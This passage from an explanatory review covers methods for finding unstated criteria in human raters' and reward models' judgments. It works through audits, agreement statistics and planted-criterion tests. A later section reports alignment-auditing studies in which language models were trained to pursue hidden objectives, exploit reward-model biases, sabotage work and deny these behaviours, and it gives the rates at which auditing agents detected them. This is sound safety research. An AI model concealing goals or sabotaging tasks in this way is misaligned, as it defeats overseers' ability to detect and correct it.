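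Language models can respond quite differently to different cues for the same demographic group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice about health, pay and the law. They conveyed the user's race through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each cue changed the answers. The kind of cue mattered more than the user's race. Changes for Black and white users correlated at 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, but changes for users of the same race correlated at only 0.66 across different kinds of cue. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users with some cues and white users with others.

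The university in the invented case is similarly ambiguous, since it may suggest good teaching, wealthy parents or a shared background with the recruiter. The audit would show that the recruiters respond to the university, but not which of these they have in mind. To find out, the auditor could add universities that separate these meanings, such as one with excellent teaching and few wealthy students.

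An audit that changes only the name can also miss part of how a screener treats real applicants, whose résumés differ in other ways. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested 620 résumés without direct identifiers and found that models could still identify the applicants' social or cultural group from the remaining prose about 76% of the time.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Auditors of reward models often have a language model rewrite an answer to change one feature, but the rewrite may change other features too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o only to rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the errors.

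One such review had a reward of −7.6. The rewritten version, without the typing errors, scored −5.6. Comparing these two scores would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. The difference between the two rewrites is zero, which is correct, because both had their typing errors removed. Across the dataset, this method kept giving an effect near zero as the researchers added more typing errors, while the single rewrite became increasingly misleading.

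The method gives the right average under two conditions. Unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must not depend on the feature under test. A rewriter that pads answers when lengthening them but removes facts when shortening them would break the first condition.

Reber and colleagues also applied the method to leading reward models. They found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested, so much of the apparent preference for length may come from other features of long answers. But some of the preference seems to be real, because Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote their answers twice, and their reward models still chose the longer version far more often than people did.

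Rewriting twice doesn't help if the instruction asks for more than one change. To make a vague answer specific, Bharadwaj and colleagues told the rewriter to go deeper into the most relevant aspect. People who preferred the specific version may have been responding to its depth.

### Unnatural cases and recognisable tests

Altering a case can draw attention to the feature being tested. People preferred lists more strongly in Bharadwaj and colleagues' altered pairs than in ordinary training data. The researchers suggest that a feature stands out more when little else differs. If so, an audit can be right about whether a criterion exists but overestimate its weight in everyday decisions.

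The decision that an audit asks a model to make can also be unrealistic. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran used, asks models whether to escalate a patient's case. A clinician who reviewed the profiles objected that triage assigns priorities and doesn't turn patients away. Experts agreed with the benchmark's labels in 67% of triage cases, compared with 88% of hiring cases.

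Models may also recognise a test and respond differently because of it. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one profile that differed only in names associated with different races, and allowed ties. The models tied the candidates every time, and did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The ties therefore show only that the models treated identical qualifications as equal, not that they were trying to appear fair.

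In other rankings, the researchers disguised the test by using profiles of varying quality and balancing the names across them. When they later asked the models what a request had been for, the models described the obvious tests as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and the disguised ones 2% of the time. The options in a multiple-choice version of the question probably suggested the answer, since the models picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised rankings and for 74% of similar rankings in which race did not vary.

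Disguised rankings are harder to analyse because the groups can end up with different applications. In one part of the study, new wording seemed to lower the ratings for Black names by 0.32 points, but those names had by chance been on weaker applications. Comparing ratings of the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01 points.

The order of the candidates can matter as much as their names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first raised candidates by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race. If the auditor also forbids ties, a model with no preference has to choose on some other basis, such as position. In *Beyond the Name*, forced choices made one group's selection rate look like 39% of another's, but the difference came from the format and the order. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) deals with this by allowing ties, repeating every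 comparison with the candidates swapped, and averaging the two results.

### Attributes that work only in combination

Suppose the recruiters care about the university only when an applicant has no experience, and then give it a weight of 2.4 instead of 1.2. Switching the university would raise the chance of an interview by 48 or 49 points for applicants without experience but would not change it for the rest. The average over the four types would be 24 points, almost the same as in the original example. An auditor who tested only experienced applicants would find no preference.

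But unequal gaps don't prove that two attributes interact. In the original example, the university has the same weight for everyone, yet the gap ranges from 19 to 29 percentage points, because a fixed change in log odds has less effect on a probability near 0% or 100%. The auditor should also check whether the gaps differ in log odds.

Real employers do seem to combine criteria in this way. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) analysed 36,880 fictitious applications from new graduates. Black men's contact rate was 5.1 percentage points lower than white men's for management jobs and 1.7 points lower for office and administrative jobs. The researchers also gave some applicants, chosen at random, extra credentials such as programming and data-analysis skills. In jobs that employers can screen against fairly objective criteria, the credentials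 narrowed the gap between white men and other applicants by about 4 points, enough to close it. They did not narrow the gap in jobs that depend more on subjective judgment. Job type was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the jobs could explain this contrast.

Some preferences in language models appear only with enough context. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that simple instructions against bias worked in bare test prompts but failed once the researchers added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

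An audit that looks for combinations needs about four times as many cases to detect an effect of the same size, because splitting the sample in two doubles the variance of each gap, and subtracting one gap from the other doubles it again. Detecting a single 25-point gap takes about 64 cases per arm, so detecting a 25-point difference between two gaps takes roughly 256.

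## What disagreement between raters shows

A counterfactual audit requires a suspected criterion and a set of altered cases. Many organisations already have another kind of evidence, because they check quality by having several people judge some of the same cases. If the judgments differ, some raters may be using a criterion that others don't. If the judgments match, the raters may share either an understanding of the guidelines or a criterion that the guidelines leave out. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) gives the first explanation, which is the usual one, saying that consistent agreement suggests a shared understanding of the guidelines.

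### Measuring agreement

Suppose two of the invented firm's recruiters judge the same 100 files, in which all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. Both give a favoured university (P) the usual weight of 1.2. On average, their decisions would look like this.

| | Second recruiter invites | Second recruiter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recruiter invites | 27 | 20 | 47 |
| First recruiter rejects | 20 | 33 | 53 |
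| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

They agree on 60 files, but two people who decided by tossing coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's *kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each recruiter invited people at random at their own overall rate. p_e is 0.47 × 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

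The two recruiters have a low kappa of 0.20 even though their policies are identical. Like a correlation between ratings, kappa means little without repeated cases to show how consistent each person is.

Kappa also depends on how common a category is. In *BAIT* (2026), two annotators looked for wording in news articles that might bias a reader. For one rare type, they agreed on 45 of 50 articles (90%), but kappa was only 0.23. One annotator marked it in three articles and the other in four, so they would have agreed on 87% by chance. For another type, one annotator marked 24 articles and the other 11, which suggests that they had different thresholds.

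Blank entries can look like disagreement. One annotator in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and much of the apparent disagreement came from the items left blank. An analyst can discover this only if the records show who made each judgment.

### Shared and divided preferences

If none of the recruiters cared about universities, kappa at the invented firm would be 0.15. It rises to 0.20 when they all share the unstated preference, because they then have one more criterion in common. High agreement therefore doesn't show that raters followed the guideline.

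Suppose that half the recruiters give P a weight of 2.4 and the other half give it none. The average weight is still 1.2, but the first half invite 95% of applicants who have T, E and P, and the second half invite 62%. By the rule of thumb for audits, about 25 decisions on such applicants from each half would be enough to detect this gap. If every recruiter used a weight of 1.2, both halves would invite 85% of these applicants and there would be no gap.

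A single coefficient for the whole firm would hardly reveal the split, since kappa for randomly chosen pairs of recruiters falls only from 0.20 to 0.17. The split is clearer when the analyst compares particular pairs. Kappa is 0.32 between two recruiters who favour the universities, 0.15 between two who don't, and 0.11 between one who does and one who doesn't.

### Splitting the variance

Instead of comparing pairs, an analyst can divide all the variation in the decisions into parts.

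1. Average the decisions on each case over all recruiters. Differences between these averages show what the recruiters respond to in common.
2. Average each recruiter's decisions over all cases. Differences here are differences in *severity*.
3. Use the repeated cases to estimate how much each recruiter's decisions vary at random.
4. Whatever variation remains comes from recruiters who respond differently to particular cases, as they would if they weighed the attributes differently.

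| Source of variation | Everyone gives P 1.2 | Half give P 2.4, half none |
|---|---|---|
| What recruiters respond to in common | 20% | 17% |
| Severity | 0% | 5% |
| Recruiter-specific weights | 0% | 6% |
| Inconsistency within each recruiter | 80% | 72% |

When everyone shares the preference, its effect falls entirely in the first row, along with the effects of the test and experience. An analyst who treats that row as the signal and the rest as error will count the unstated criterion as signal.

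When the recruiters are split, the half who favour the universities invite 58% of all applicants and the other half invite 35%. The whole difference comes from applicants from the favoured universities, where the rates are 80% and 35%. Both halves invite 35% of applicants from other universities. If we looked only at the overall rates, part of the disagreement could seem to come from one half being stricter.

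The next step is to find out whether the recruiter-specific part follows an identifiable feature or group. At the invented firm, weights fitted separately to each recruiter's decisions would fall into two groups only for P, one near 2.4 and the other near zero. Movva and colleagues looked for such differences in the Community Alignment dataset, which identifies each annotator. The weight on using lists rather than paragraphs varied almost twice as much between annotators as any other weight, and an estimated 18% of annotators went against the general preference for lists.

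Some of the preferences they found varied with country, gender or politics. But demographic groups can be a poor guide to individual raters. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) examined how about 1,400 people used a 0–100 rating scale. Of six background characteristics, only gender had a clear effect, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in raters' baselines.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split the variance in a real labelling task by source. For 500 pairs of sentences, four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, each annotator judged the validity of each label and explanation without knowing who had written it. On the log-odds scale, the variance was 1.16 for differences in the judges' strictness and 0.94 for differences between items. Particular pairings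 of labeller and judge added 0.23, meaning that some people accepted each other's reasoning more often than their general strictness would predict.

Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators' disagreements mostly reflect stable individual readings rather than errors about a single correct answer. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Four people are too few to estimate well how much people vary, and the results depended nearly as much on the items as on the judges. The pairings also include each annotator judging their own labels, which might account for some of the 0.23. Chew and colleagues also caution that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut, such as relying on how many words the two sentences have in common.

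### Graders of job interviews

Companies that sell automated interview scoring train their software on human grades, so differences between graders could affect applicants' scores. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) studied such differences in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, a working paper hosted by the Brookings Institution. The assessment firm Aspiring Minds supplied 100 recorded interviews with job seekers. The graders were 926 people in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace, and 1,133 people in India with human resources experience.

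Each grader judged three randomly chosen interviews, presented as text, sound or video, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to hire the person. Graders also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes and ways of deciding. The researchers then tested whether these traits predicted the ratings, but only for the sound and video versions.

In both the United States and India, graders gave higher ratings if they trusted their feelings more, tried harder to find the best possible option, or believed more strongly in their own culture's superiority. More patriotic American graders and Indian graders who supported women's rights more strongly gave lower ratings. The paper is inconsistent about whether American graders who were better with numbers gave higher or lower ratings.

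Most of these results concern severity. A grader who trusts their feelings and gives everyone half a point more does not change the ranking of the candidates they grade, although a candidate who happens to get harsh graders is still at a disadvantage. There was also some evidence of grader-specific weights. Among the Indian graders, belief in cultural superiority affected the ratings of men and women differently.

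The study has serious weaknesses. Only 317 of the Indian participants passed the attention checks, although Teodorescu and colleagues report similar results with and without the others. Their total for the American grades doesn't match the sum of its parts. Two of the five authors worked for the assessment firm, which could review the paper.

Their claim that the firm's AI corrects graders' biases is also mistaken. They subtracted each human rating from the AI's score for the same candidate and found that traits associated with higher human ratings were associated with a smaller difference. This follows from the subtraction. If trusting one's feelings adds half a point to the human rating and the AI's score stays the same, the difference falls by half a point.

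None of these graders had helped train the firm's commercial product, so the study doesn't show that their traits influenced it. For that product, the firm had dropped graders whose scores correlated poorly with other graders' and differed from them by an average of more than one point on a five-point scale. It then averaged the scores of at least three graders per video, which would not remove the effect of a habit that most of them shared.

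### Conditions that raters share

Working conditions can give raters a shared habit even if their habits differed at first. The audit framework by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk is meant to detect such habits, especially the shift toward comforting answers that they suspect occurs when raters are under strain. Suppose raters would normally split evenly between a comforting answer and a practical one, and strain makes each of them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting one. Two raters will then agree 54.5% of the time instead of 50%, which would look like an improvement in an agreement check.

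Testing the reward model on comparisons set aside from training would not reveal the problem if the same workforce had made them. A reward model that had learned the shift would predict those comparisons better than one that had not.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for changes over time instead. A rater's choices might drift during a session, or many raters' choices might change together after a change in workload or a surge of distressing material. If choices stayed stable after the analyst allowed for topic, guidelines and model version, that would count against the hypothesis. A developer could also repeat some comparisons at the beginning and end of a shift to see whether raters who change their answers tend to change them in the same direction.

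Nobody has yet tested the framework on raters. One of its main predictions is that raters increasingly favour unconditional validation as their exposure to distressing content accumulates, and testing this requires records that only the companies hold. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot with 200 prompts and three successive versions of one open model, but it would test only whether their measures of emotional style work, not whether strain changes raters' judgments.

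### Raters with different aims

A standard reward model is trained on everyone's comparisons together, with no information about who made each one or what they were trying to judge. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences the judgments but is missing from the model's input. They prove that the model then ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of being chosen over each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a model that can give each option any score.

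Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open a lock without a key. Answer A gives full instructions, B explains the principle and recommends a locksmith, and C refuses to help. Sixty percent of the raters judge the answers by helpfulness and rank them A, B, C. The other 40 percent worry about burglary but dislike needless refusals, so they rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda count |
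|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (instructions) | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (principle) | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C (refusal) | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B has the highest Borda count, although most raters prefer A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these percentages gives C a score of 0, A a score of 1.24 and B a score of 1.55. It therefore predicts that raters will choose B over A 58% of the time, but they do so 40% of the time. No set of three scores could reproduce all the percentages.

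The result also depends on choices unrelated to the raters' views of A and B. If the developer had never included refusals in the data, A would win by 60% to 40%. A would also win if the developer took a majority vote on each pair before training, as many do. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this step replaces Borda count with a rule that counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. Raters could also change the outcome by misreporting their preferences. If the first group pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would come first.

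Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well-off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave out the grant, although poorer students would gain far more from the information than well-off students would lose by reading it.

Their remedy is to have the model predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In the lock example, B could score 2 and C 1, while A has a 60% chance of scoring 3 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. These scores reproduce every percentage in the table. A's wide spread shows that raters disagree about it, even though the data contain no record of the two groups.

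To summarise the spread over a whole dataset, they calculate

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance within each answer)

The average scores here are 1.8, 2 and 1, with a variance of 0.19. The variances within the answers are 2.16, 0 and 0, which average 0.72. So r² is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.72) = 0.21, and the other 79% of the variation comes from something that isn't in the model's input. Other scores in the same order would fit the comparisons equally well but give a different r², so r² is useful mainly for comparing datasets with the same kind of model.

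Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which some comparisons concern helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version of their model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 on the harmlessness comparisons. When they combined the two without labels, r² fell to 0.53.

The researchers also tested prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The best of the new models reduced this to 13% when the researchers ranked answers by a score near the bottom of each answer's distribution, which penalises answers that some raters strongly dislike. When they ranked answers by average score, the new models did worse than the standard one.

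A low r² shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it. Random errors by raters also lower r². And if all raters share a preference for something visible in the answers, such as length, the preference adds no spread, so the method can't detect it.

Raters often disagree about the same answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that 24% of answers in a dataset with repeated ratings received both low and high marks for helpfulness. The paper's reward model also predicts distributions, which more often had several peaks when people disagreed more about an answer.

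### Models with separate weights for each rater

If the records identify the raters, a model can learn about each of them. Raj started with one reward model trained on everyone's comparisons in PRISM, then fitted a baseline and a slope that convert its scores into each person's ratings. Some people had given only a few ratings, so the method moves each estimate toward the average, with larger adjustments for less certain estimates. For example, if a rater's baseline appears to be 10 points above average, but the uncertainty in that estimate is as large as the real variation between raters, the method reduces the estimate to 5 points above average.

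This adjustment reduced the typical error in predicted ratings from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. The model still predicted 68% of comparisons correctly, because raising or stretching one person's scores doesn't change the order of the answers. Most of the gain remained when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores, so that part came from knowing how generous each rater was. The method therefore corrects for how severely people rate but provides little evidence about the criteria they use.

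To represent raters with different criteria, a model needs different weights for them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes LoRe, a method that learns a few scoring functions shared by all raters and gives each rater a separate set of weights on them. At the divided firm, one function might score test results and experience, and another might score the university. Half the recruiters would have a weight of zero on the university function. Movva and colleagues gave annotators individual weights on only one feature, whether a response used paragraphs or lists, which was the feature on which annotators differed most. With 16 conversations from each person, this improved their measure of predictive accuracy by only 1.1%.

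The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition asked entrants to predict both individual raters' labels and the overall spread of labels in four datasets. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the system that won both tasks, which used examples of each rater's earlier judgments. Further training on each dataset helped when the dataset was large, and using a bigger model did not make up for skipping this training.

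All these methods need several judgments from each rater. If each recruiter at the divided firm had judged only one file, the firm would see that 79% of applicants with T, E and P got an interview, instead of 85%. It would probably conclude that everyone had a slightly weaker preference. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per rater can't distinguish people who are all indifferent from two equal groups with strong opposing views, but two can under fairly mild assumptions.

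### Error or information

Researchers disagree about what to do with conflicting judgments. One tradition, dating to Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, assumes that each case has one correct label and estimates how reliable each rater is. According to *Judging with Confidence* (2025), such methods can produce good data from non-experts and do better than majority vote. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes that when two AI judges strongly disagree about an answer, the training procedure should replace that answer's reward with the average for its group, so that the answer has no influence on the model.

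Other researchers want to preserve disagreement, especially on subjective questions. The psychological research cited in *Judging with Confidence* suggests that people with the same evidence can reasonably reach different conclusions because they weigh it differently or define the problem differently. If so, deleting the cases where raters disagree would hide a conflict the developer should know about.

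The two sides partly address different kinds of variation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to raters whose own answers change with time, wording or the order of the options. This targets inconsistency within a rater and could leave stable differences between raters intact. Chew and colleagues would first split the variance by source, then choose an approach. If most disagreement comes from difficult items, a single label per case is reasonable, but if it comes from stable differences between people, the model should represent those differences.

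Filtering raters by agreement or consistency can still favour the wrong ones. At the divided firm, a recruiter who prefers certain universities has an average kappa of 0.21 with her colleagues, while one who ignores universities has 0.13. The first recruiter is also more consistent, because her strong preference makes her decisions more predictable. She repeats her own decision on an identical file 67% of the time, compared with 61% for the second. A firm that trusted recruiters for their agreement or consistency would rely more on those who apply the unstated criterion. It would have to compare the weight each recruiter gives each criterion with the guideline to discover that the others followed the stated criteria more closely.

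## How well the tests find a criterion known to be there

When a test finds no unstated criterion, either there is none or the test missed it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) points out that real data can't show which is true, because nobody has a complete list of the criteria behind real decisions.

An analyst can check how well a test works by *planting* a criterion, which means altering some decisions, or training a model, so that a known feature affects the outcome. The analyst then runs the test. The *hit rate* is how often the test detects a criterion that is there, and the *false alarm rate* is how often it indicates one that isn't.

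The invented firm could copy its records, add a line about gardening to a random half of the résumés, and change half of that group's rejections to invitations. This would raise the group's interview rate from 47% to about 73%, roughly the same gap that a favoured university makes. The analyst would then repeat this with new random draws and count how often the test detects gardening. Repeating it with the line added but no decisions changed would give the false alarm rate.

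Neither rate means much without the other. The table assumes 100 decisions by one recruiter and a criterion with the university's weight of 1.2.

| What the analyst tests | Hit rate | Chance of a false alarm if no criterion is there |
|---|---|---|
| Only the suspected feature, at the 5% level | 74% | 5% |
| 32 features, each at the 5% level | 74% | 81% |
| 32 features, with the Bonferroni correction | 29% | 5% |

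These rates also determine how much a null result should lower the analyst's confidence that the recruiter cared about a feature. If that confidence starts at 50%, it falls to 21% when the single test finds nothing, but only to 42% when the corrected search finds nothing.

A planted criterion must actually determine the outcome of the comparisons it is meant to decide. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) describes a way to build such comparisons around a written criterion. One set of AI judges scores the answers with the criterion in view and another scores them without it. The method uses these scores to drop situations in which the criterion makes no difference and to favour pairs in which it explains why one answer wins.

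### Known preferences in recorded choices

Plunkett and colleagues assigned weights to their invented decision makers, so the comparison of stated and revealed weights can be tested against known values. Weights fitted to the trained models' choices correlated with the assigned ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models' own reports matched their choices much less closely. Fitting weights to choices therefore works well, at least when the analyst knows which five attributes to include.

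The self-reports are less dependable, because a model can follow the planted weights closely and still describe its own decisions badly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained an open model on the same kind of task and saved it at two points. At the earlier point, its choices already followed the planted weights closely (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). At the later point, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report its weights.

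Fitted weights can also be inaccurate. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) simulated evaluators with known preferences. Linear regression did about as well as the paper's new method when evaluators added up weighted criteria, but much worse when they multiplied the criteria together or judged each case by its weakest point.

A mismatch between stated and fitted weights may also come from the measurements. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that raters' stated priorities in the PRISM dataset agreed with the qualities they perceived in answers but, on average, had almost no relation to measures computed from the text. An analyst who used only the text measures could wrongly conclude that the raters were using a criterion they hadn't stated.

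To test automated discovery, Findeis and colleagues made three datasets of 30 comparisons, each following three known principles. One dataset favoured cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. Another favoured false, useless and impolite answers. The principles their method recovered often closely matched the planted ones. But the test was easy, because each principle decided a third of the comparisons. The researchers also compared the lists by reading them and did not calculate a hit rate.

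A list of principles can predict the choices without being right. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, confirmed the warning by Findeis and colleagues that quite different lists can fit equally well. The predicted choice also depends on how a list is applied. Given the same list, a simple majority vote among its principles and a language model that read the whole list chose the same answer only 73% of the time.

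Candidates from a search therefore need a second check. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a dataset with well-known flaws, in which models judge how two sentences are logically related. Their search rediscovered two known shortcuts, relying on shared words and on negation. They then edited features out of the examples to see whether the models' predictions changed. One model relied on nine of ten features, while another trained on the same data relied on six. In a separate test on review sentiment, the method found patterns in the data but none that the model used.

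*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar check to explanations of reward models' scores. If an explanation is right, adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that score. Plausible explanations failed more often than they passed. Only 35–38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both checks, compared with 38–48% for an explainer trained on the results of such edits. However, nobody knew the right explanations in advance, and some of the failures may come from poor rewriting of the answers.

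Eldagla and colleagues tested disagreement analysis with 60 simulated raters who had different known tastes and judged the same answers. In one run, a single set of weights for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while separate weights for each rater predicted 91%. On average, a rater's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another rater's. In PRISM and Community Alignment, separate weights did not reliably improve predictions.

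To test whether PRISM had too little data per rater to reveal differences in preference, researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of its raters. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, so the method could have found a strong difference between groups. It could still have missed weaker ones, such as the differences over lists that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment. The method was also poor at telling individuals apart, and even in the simulations it matched about half of the raters to someone else's tastes.

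Eldagla and colleagues also found a criterion introduced by accident in the published code for LoRe, the earlier method with separate weights for each rater. The code stored preferred answers as ordinary text but rejected ones as programming lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the preferred answer by its punctuation, and it got about 98% of held-out choices right. After the researchers corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%. The held-out choices had not exposed the error because the same code had formatted them.

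### Models with planted behaviours

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes repeating it with AI agents. An agent working alone found the objective 13% of the time and tended to get stuck on its early guesses. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The most useful tools were a search of the training data and methods for examining the model's internals. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so they may do worse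 on other models.

Another of Anthropic's agents was told which behaviour to test for, and in 88% of runs it built a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The 88% and the 13% come from different tasks and models, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that testing for a suspected behaviour is much easier than working out which behaviour to suspect.

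*AuditBench* extends the game to 56 models, with 14 planted behaviours such as flattery and a secret political loyalty. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a hit if any guess was right.

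The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only use ordinary chat. The most helpful additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. The same technique did not improve the success rate when the agent had to write the openings itself, and the agent never used it in two thirds of those runs.

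Tools that examine a model's internal workings helped the agent with only some models. They raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against admitting the behaviour, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training. Across all tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

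Detection also depended on how visible the behaviour was. The agent reliably found flattery through chat, because the models flattered users in ordinary conversation, but it found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs. Summaries of longer conversations, in which another agent had probed the model, raised this to 41 of 64. A developer looking for sycophancy should therefore not rely on short conversations.

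These hit rates don't measure how often the agent would flag a model with nothing planted in it. Most of its ten guesses must be wrong or concern quirks the model already had, and a real auditor would have to check all ten.

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for owls in one small model and for the soft drink Fanta in another. An auditing agent that did not know the subject of either preference found them in 37% and 33% of sessions, respectively. But in roughly 25% of sessions, it reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. At that rate, an auditor who ran ten independent sessions and believed any single report would have about a 94% chance of being misled by at least one such false alarm.

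To make the planted preferences easier to find, Talaei and colleagues trained a small add-on that made the original model imitate the suspect one. The add-on was too small to copy everything, so it copied mainly the strongest consistent difference. Detection rose to 70% for owls and 100% for Fanta. Larger add-ons also learned the preference, but they learned to keep it out of unrelated answers, so detection improved little or not at all. The method needs the suspect model's output probabilities and the original model, which outsiders often don't have.

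A test is fairer when some of the audited models are clean. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent correctly distinguished three models trained to sabotage work from two that were not.

Planted behaviours are an imperfect guide to habits that a model picked up from its raters. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour planted by narrow training may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops more diffusely. On the other hand, they trained their models not to admit the behaviour, and a model that learned from its raters to favour long answers has had no such training.

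### Comparing the four approaches

An advantage of counterfactual audits is that random assignment lets the auditor calculate the hit rate and the false alarm rate in advance. With 64 files per version, the invented firm's audit would detect a 25-point gap 80% of the time and would raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no gap. These figures assume that the two versions differ only in the intended attribute and that nobody recognises the test.

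| Approach | What it needs | What it can establish | What it misses | What a null result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated-versus-revealed test | Evaluators who will answer questions, and cases with recorded attributes | A recorded attribute has more or less weight than the evaluators say | Attributes that nobody recorded | The evaluators' account roughly fits their decisions on the recorded attributes |
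| Automated discovery | Many decisions and the full material behind them | A feature predicts the decisions, so it is worth testing | Rare criteria, features that never vary, and the difference between a cause and a proxy | Very little, unless the same search has recovered a planted criterion of similar size |
| Counterfactual audit | A named suspect, and evaluators or a model to judge new cases | Changing the attribute changes the decision | Every attribute that the auditor did not change | Any average effect in such cases is probably smaller than the audit could detect |
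| Disagreement analysis | Several judgments from each rater, with a record of who made them | Raters differ in strictness or in what they weigh | Criteria that all raters share | Large differences are unlikely, but everyone may share the same unstated criterion |

### Which test to run first

None of these studies ran all four approaches on the same planted criterion. The test orders suggested here are based mainly on reasoning about what each test needs and how one test could spoil another's results.

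If the evaluators are still available, the firm should begin by asking them an open question about what they look for, because every later step might suggest an answer. The analyst can then search the old records for possible unstated criteria without telling the evaluators. Next, several evaluators judge the same set of prepared files, in which the stated criteria and the possible unstated ones vary at random. The analyst can use this one set of decisions to fit weights, run a counterfactual audit and measure disagreement. Asking evaluators to divide points among listed attributes should come last, since the list would reveal what the audit was about. A firm that already suspects the university is an unstated criterion could skip the search to save time, but would learn nothing about criteria it hadn't thought of.

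If only old decisions remain, the analyst can sensibly start by planting a criterion in a copy of the records. If the search can't find a planted preference as large as the ones the firm worries about, finding nothing in the real records would not be reassuring. If it can, the analyst searches one part of the real records and tests the strongest candidate criteria on the rest. Disagreement analysis comes next if the records identify the evaluators, because the search supplies features on which to compare them. It could come first if the firm had assigned files to recruiters at random, since differences between recruiters' interview rates would then be hard to attribute to the applicants. Without new decisions from the evaluators, the analyst usually can't tell a criterion from its proxy, even by auditing a model trained on the records.

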